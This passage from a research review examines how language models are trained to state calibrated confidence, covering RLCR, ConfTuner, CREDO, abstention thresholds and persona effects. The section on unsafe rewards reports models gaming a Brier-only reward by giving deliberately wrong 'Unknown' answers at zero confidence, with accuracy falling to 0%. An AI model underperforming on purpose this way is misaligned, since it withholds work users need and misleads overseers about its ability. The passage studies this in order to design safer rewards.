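A model that wrote 100% every time would get the same figures as the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward. It would be overconfident by 37 points on HotpotQA and 46 on the other sets, and its confidence would never distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other sets it roughly halved the untrained model's error, to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. The HotpotQA result may also overstate how well the method works, because a missing paragraph gives the model a visible reason for doubt. A simulated adviser seldom gets such a sign that its briefing is incomplete.

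Improving calibration sometimes lowers accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison with other models trained on mathematics. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy in mathematics was 52.1% after RLCR and 59.5% after training with the right-or-wrong reward. The derivation shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that behaviour. RLCR still improved this model's calibration on other subjects, where its ECE was 0.28 instead of 0.53. Lee and Lee's own method also has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning. It raised accuracy in mathematics to 56.7%, recovering more than half of the loss, and lowered the ECE on other subjects to 0.19.

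### Training the confidence token directly

RLCR rewards a whole response, including the reasoning and the answer, while *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only how a model expresses confidence in an answer it has already produced. Earlier fine-tuning methods needed a target for each confidence statement, such as the model's average accuracy on similar questions, but ConfTuner needs only a record of whether each answer was right.

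The model has a probability $q_i$ of writing each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

This is the model's expected Brier score, given how likely it is to write each percentage. The expected penalty grows with the distance between the stated percentage and the true chance $p$ of being right, so the model does best by putting all its probability on the percentage closest to $p$.

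Li and colleagues also trained on HotpotQA. Their published averages include HotpotQA itself, where the gains were often largest. Leaving it out gives these average errors on the other four sets:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.210 |

ConfTuner trains models on percentages, but its models also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives did when expressing confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". This matters for role-play because characters rarely speak in percentages.

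### Abstaining below a threshold

Some users would rather have the model stay silent when it is likely to be wrong than state its confidence as a number. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and penalising each mistake by $t/(1-t)$. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, using a different random threshold for each question.

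In preliminary tests, the method failed. The model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt. It also abstained too much at a threshold of zero, where wrong guesses carry no penalty.

Wu and colleagues then had the model state a confidence $c$ with every answer, and let a program withhold the answer if $c$ fell below the threshold. They rescaled the rewards so that a right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $2t-1$, and averaged them over all thresholds. For thresholds up to $c$ the program gives the answer, and above $c$ it abstains, so the average is

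$$\int_0^c(2z-1)\,dt+\int_c^1(2t-1)\,dt=2zc-c^2=z-(c-z)^2.$$

This is the RLCR reward, so training a model to report its confidence honestly also trains it for every abstention threshold at once. Users can choose the threshold afterwards, so a cautious analyst and an instructor who wants every question answered could use the same model.

The researchers measured how much each model's ratio of right to wrong answers improved when it could abstain instead of answering every question. On competition mathematics, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for the small trained model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. This measure compares each model only with itself, so the small model wasn't necessarily right more often than GPT-5. On SimpleQA, the small model's calibration error was similar to those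 of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it had trained only on mathematics and answered far fewer questions correctly.

### Rewards that make it pay to give up

Small changes to the reward can remove its protection against deliberately wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out which rewards are safe from this problem and trained small models with both safe and unsafe ones. They name a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill as the closest earlier work on rewarding accuracy and honesty together.

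With the Brier penalty multiplied by $k$, an honest model earns on average

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

For $k=1$ this is $p^2$. For $k=2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. If the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, the deliberately wrong answer earns at least as much as an honest attempt on every question.

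Tan and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR ($k=1$) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty doubled ($k=2$) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled penalty did proportionally the most damage on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. A model trained with an unsafe reward might end up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, but this doesn't always happen. The doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

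A model can be very well calibrated and still have low accuracy, which would be easy to overlook in a simulation. A simulated expert who answers "I don't know" to every difficult question may seem modest and true to character.

### Confidence values the model never tries

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the responses it produces, so it can't learn to state 30% confidence if it almost never does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined the confidence that three open models stated before calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the models' responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated confidence was mostly high even when the answers were wrong.

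Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all the values it writes. The push that training gives towards value $i$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

For example, a model might have a 30% chance of being right but write 90% in 99 runs out of 100 and 30% in the other. The Brier penalty averages 0.57 when it writes 90% and 0.21 when it writes 30%, so the average reward is $J=-0.566$ and the push towards the honest 30% is $0.01\times0.356\approx0.0036$. If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.09, about 25 times as strong.

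When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The model became less confident on average, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To address this, the researchers add a stage of training on examples before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target halfway between the share of successful attempts and its own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for the right answers and 20% for the wrong ones. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises writing low values as often as high ones.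 They train it on the reasoning only when the answer is right, to avoid teaching it to copy its mistakes.

Starting RLCR from this point lowered its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 in mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other subjects. The extra stage also improved the average calibration of four other reinforcement learning methods. Used alone, however, it lowered AUROC on other subjects below that of the original model.

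Models that state their confidence before they reason have a similar problem. In *CALIBER* (2026), these early estimates collapsed to a few values and stayed there unless a first stage of training rewarded only the early estimate.

### The cost of writing confidence as text

Even a model that tries many values loses information when it has to write one of them down. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, point out that a number sampled as text adds noise. If the written number has average $\bar q$ and variance $v$, its expected squared distance from a target $t$ is

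$$(\bar q-t)^2+v.$$

If 70% is correct, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half has an average squared error 0.01 higher than if it always wrote 70%. It can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number for a given answer. In practice, models settle on a few numbers for all their answers, so right and wrong answers get the same numbers. Sampling also prevents the most direct form of training, because a small change in the model's weights doesn't produce a small change in a number it has already written.

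Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence. This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly. After training on mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable cut-offs for accepting or rejecting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. When each model gave only the most confident 80% of its answers, 96.2% were right with CREDO and 91.0% with RLCR.

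Part of the benefit is available without retraining. Fan and colleagues took models that write their confidence and averaged the digits each model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. In every case, this average separated right answers from wrong ones better than the written number did. In mathematics, for instance, it raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.86 for a model trained only to answer correctly.

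RLCR training raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.82 on self-contained programming problems, which makes it plausible that agents could learn to predict their own failure. Kaddour and colleagues only prompted their agents for an estimate, and those agents scored between 0.51 and 0.64 on their finished software repairs. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since a repair takes many steps in a large existing program. The RLCR result doesn't show that the training would work over such a long task.

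### Accuracy near the training data, consistency further away

All these methods work less well on unfamiliar questions. The best explanation comes from Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each of ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely it was to answer correctly. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

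They compared the trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, it is

$$1-\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\ln p_j}{\ln M},$$

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one.

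If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't. The two measures are similar when the model is usually right, but if it reliably makes the same mistake, its consistency is high and its accuracy is low.

Before training, the models' written confidence estimates barely correlated with accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Some of this improvement may come from a change in method, because the trained confidence came from a small classifier attached to the model instead of from written estimates.

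What the trained confidence followed depended on the subject. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the correlations were:

| Test questions | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered specialties absent from training. On medical questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, the model greatly overestimated its accuracy. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing among four options, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

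Yax and colleagues tested each trained model on all the subjects to check that distance from the training data was responsible. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy in arithmetic but tracked consistency more closely in science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer to consistency and further from accuracy as the questions became less similar to the training data. Models learned early in training to make their confidence track consistency, and this carried over to new subjects. They learned to make it track accuracy later, and only for familiar kinds of question.

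Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can estimate from its own state how strongly it favours an answer, but has to learn from experience how often it is right about a subject. Because training text contains falsehoods, a model may favour a false answer as strongly as a true one, with no internal difference between the two cases.

Trained confidence still has some use away from the training data. Even on the medical questions, its correlation with accuracy was 0.81, because a competent model's consistent answers are mostly right. The study is limited in that the models answered without reasoning first, and the training left them unable to answer questions, so the original models had to supply the answers. A large model that reasons about its doubts, as in RLCR, might do better.

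ConfTuner's results are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. After training, Llama and Ministral had their largest error outside HotpotQA on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where their error had also been largest before training.

### A persona whose answers are consistent and wrong

The simulated medieval astronomer, who says in every run that the Sun goes round the Earth, has a consistency close to 1 and an accuracy close to 0. If the model has been trained to base its stated confidence on consistency, it will report nearly 100% confidence. That figure fits the astronomer's certainty but misleads a user who wants to know whether the claim is true. The user may trust the figure more because the developer advertises the model as calibrated.

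If the training had included many astronomy questions, the model's stated confidence might track accuracy instead. The astronomer would then declare that the Sun goes round the Earth and give the claim a 2% chance of being true, which helps the user but makes the character unconvincing. After the same training, the stated confidence could therefore reflect the character's conviction on one subject and the likely truth of the claim on another, and the user usually can't tell how close a question is to the training data.

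If a vivid persona made a model's answers more uniform, confidence based on their consistency would also rise, even if they were no more accurate. This is an inference from Yax and colleagues' results, since their models weren't playing characters.

Calibration training could also help with simulated respondents. Schwager and colleagues compared their models' predictions with the real reactions of users of the Luxembourgish news site. The smaller of their two models predicted only 49% of likes and dislikes correctly, and its confidence averaged 0.65 even when it was wrong. A researcher could train a model like this with the RLCR reward, setting $z=1$ when the simulated answer matches the real one. An honest $c$ would then be the chance that the real person would give that answer, which differs from the chance that a claim is true and from how sure the person feels.

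However, the RLCR reward would make the lack of variety worse. If 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes, the model gets the highest reward by answering yes for all of them with 60% confidence. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but every simulated person would say yes. To recover the real split, the researcher would have to sample answers from the model's stated probabilities instead of using its answers directly.

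### Whether the training would carry over into a role

In all the experiments described above, the model answered questions without playing a character, so the results can't show whether calibration training still works under a persona prompt. The results on unfamiliar subjects give some reason to expect a partial benefit, but a persona can change how sure the model sounds even when the question stays the same.

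The format of the trained responses may help separate the model's confidence estimate from the character's words. An RLCR model writes its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and its confidence in separately marked parts. The astronomer could speak in the first part, and the model could give its own estimate in the last. With CREDO, the estimate needn't appear in the character's words. In both cases, though, the model produces its estimate after reading the persona and writing the character's answer, and either could affect the estimate.

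A direct test would compare two versions of one model, one trained with RLCR and the other with the right-or-wrong reward. Both would answer the same factual questions as a surgeon, as a student and with no persona. Researchers would check how well each version's stated confidence matched its accuracy and how much that confidence changed with the role. If the RLCR version were well calibrated without a persona but stated much higher confidence as the surgeon, with no gain in accuracy, its training would not have carried over to that role.
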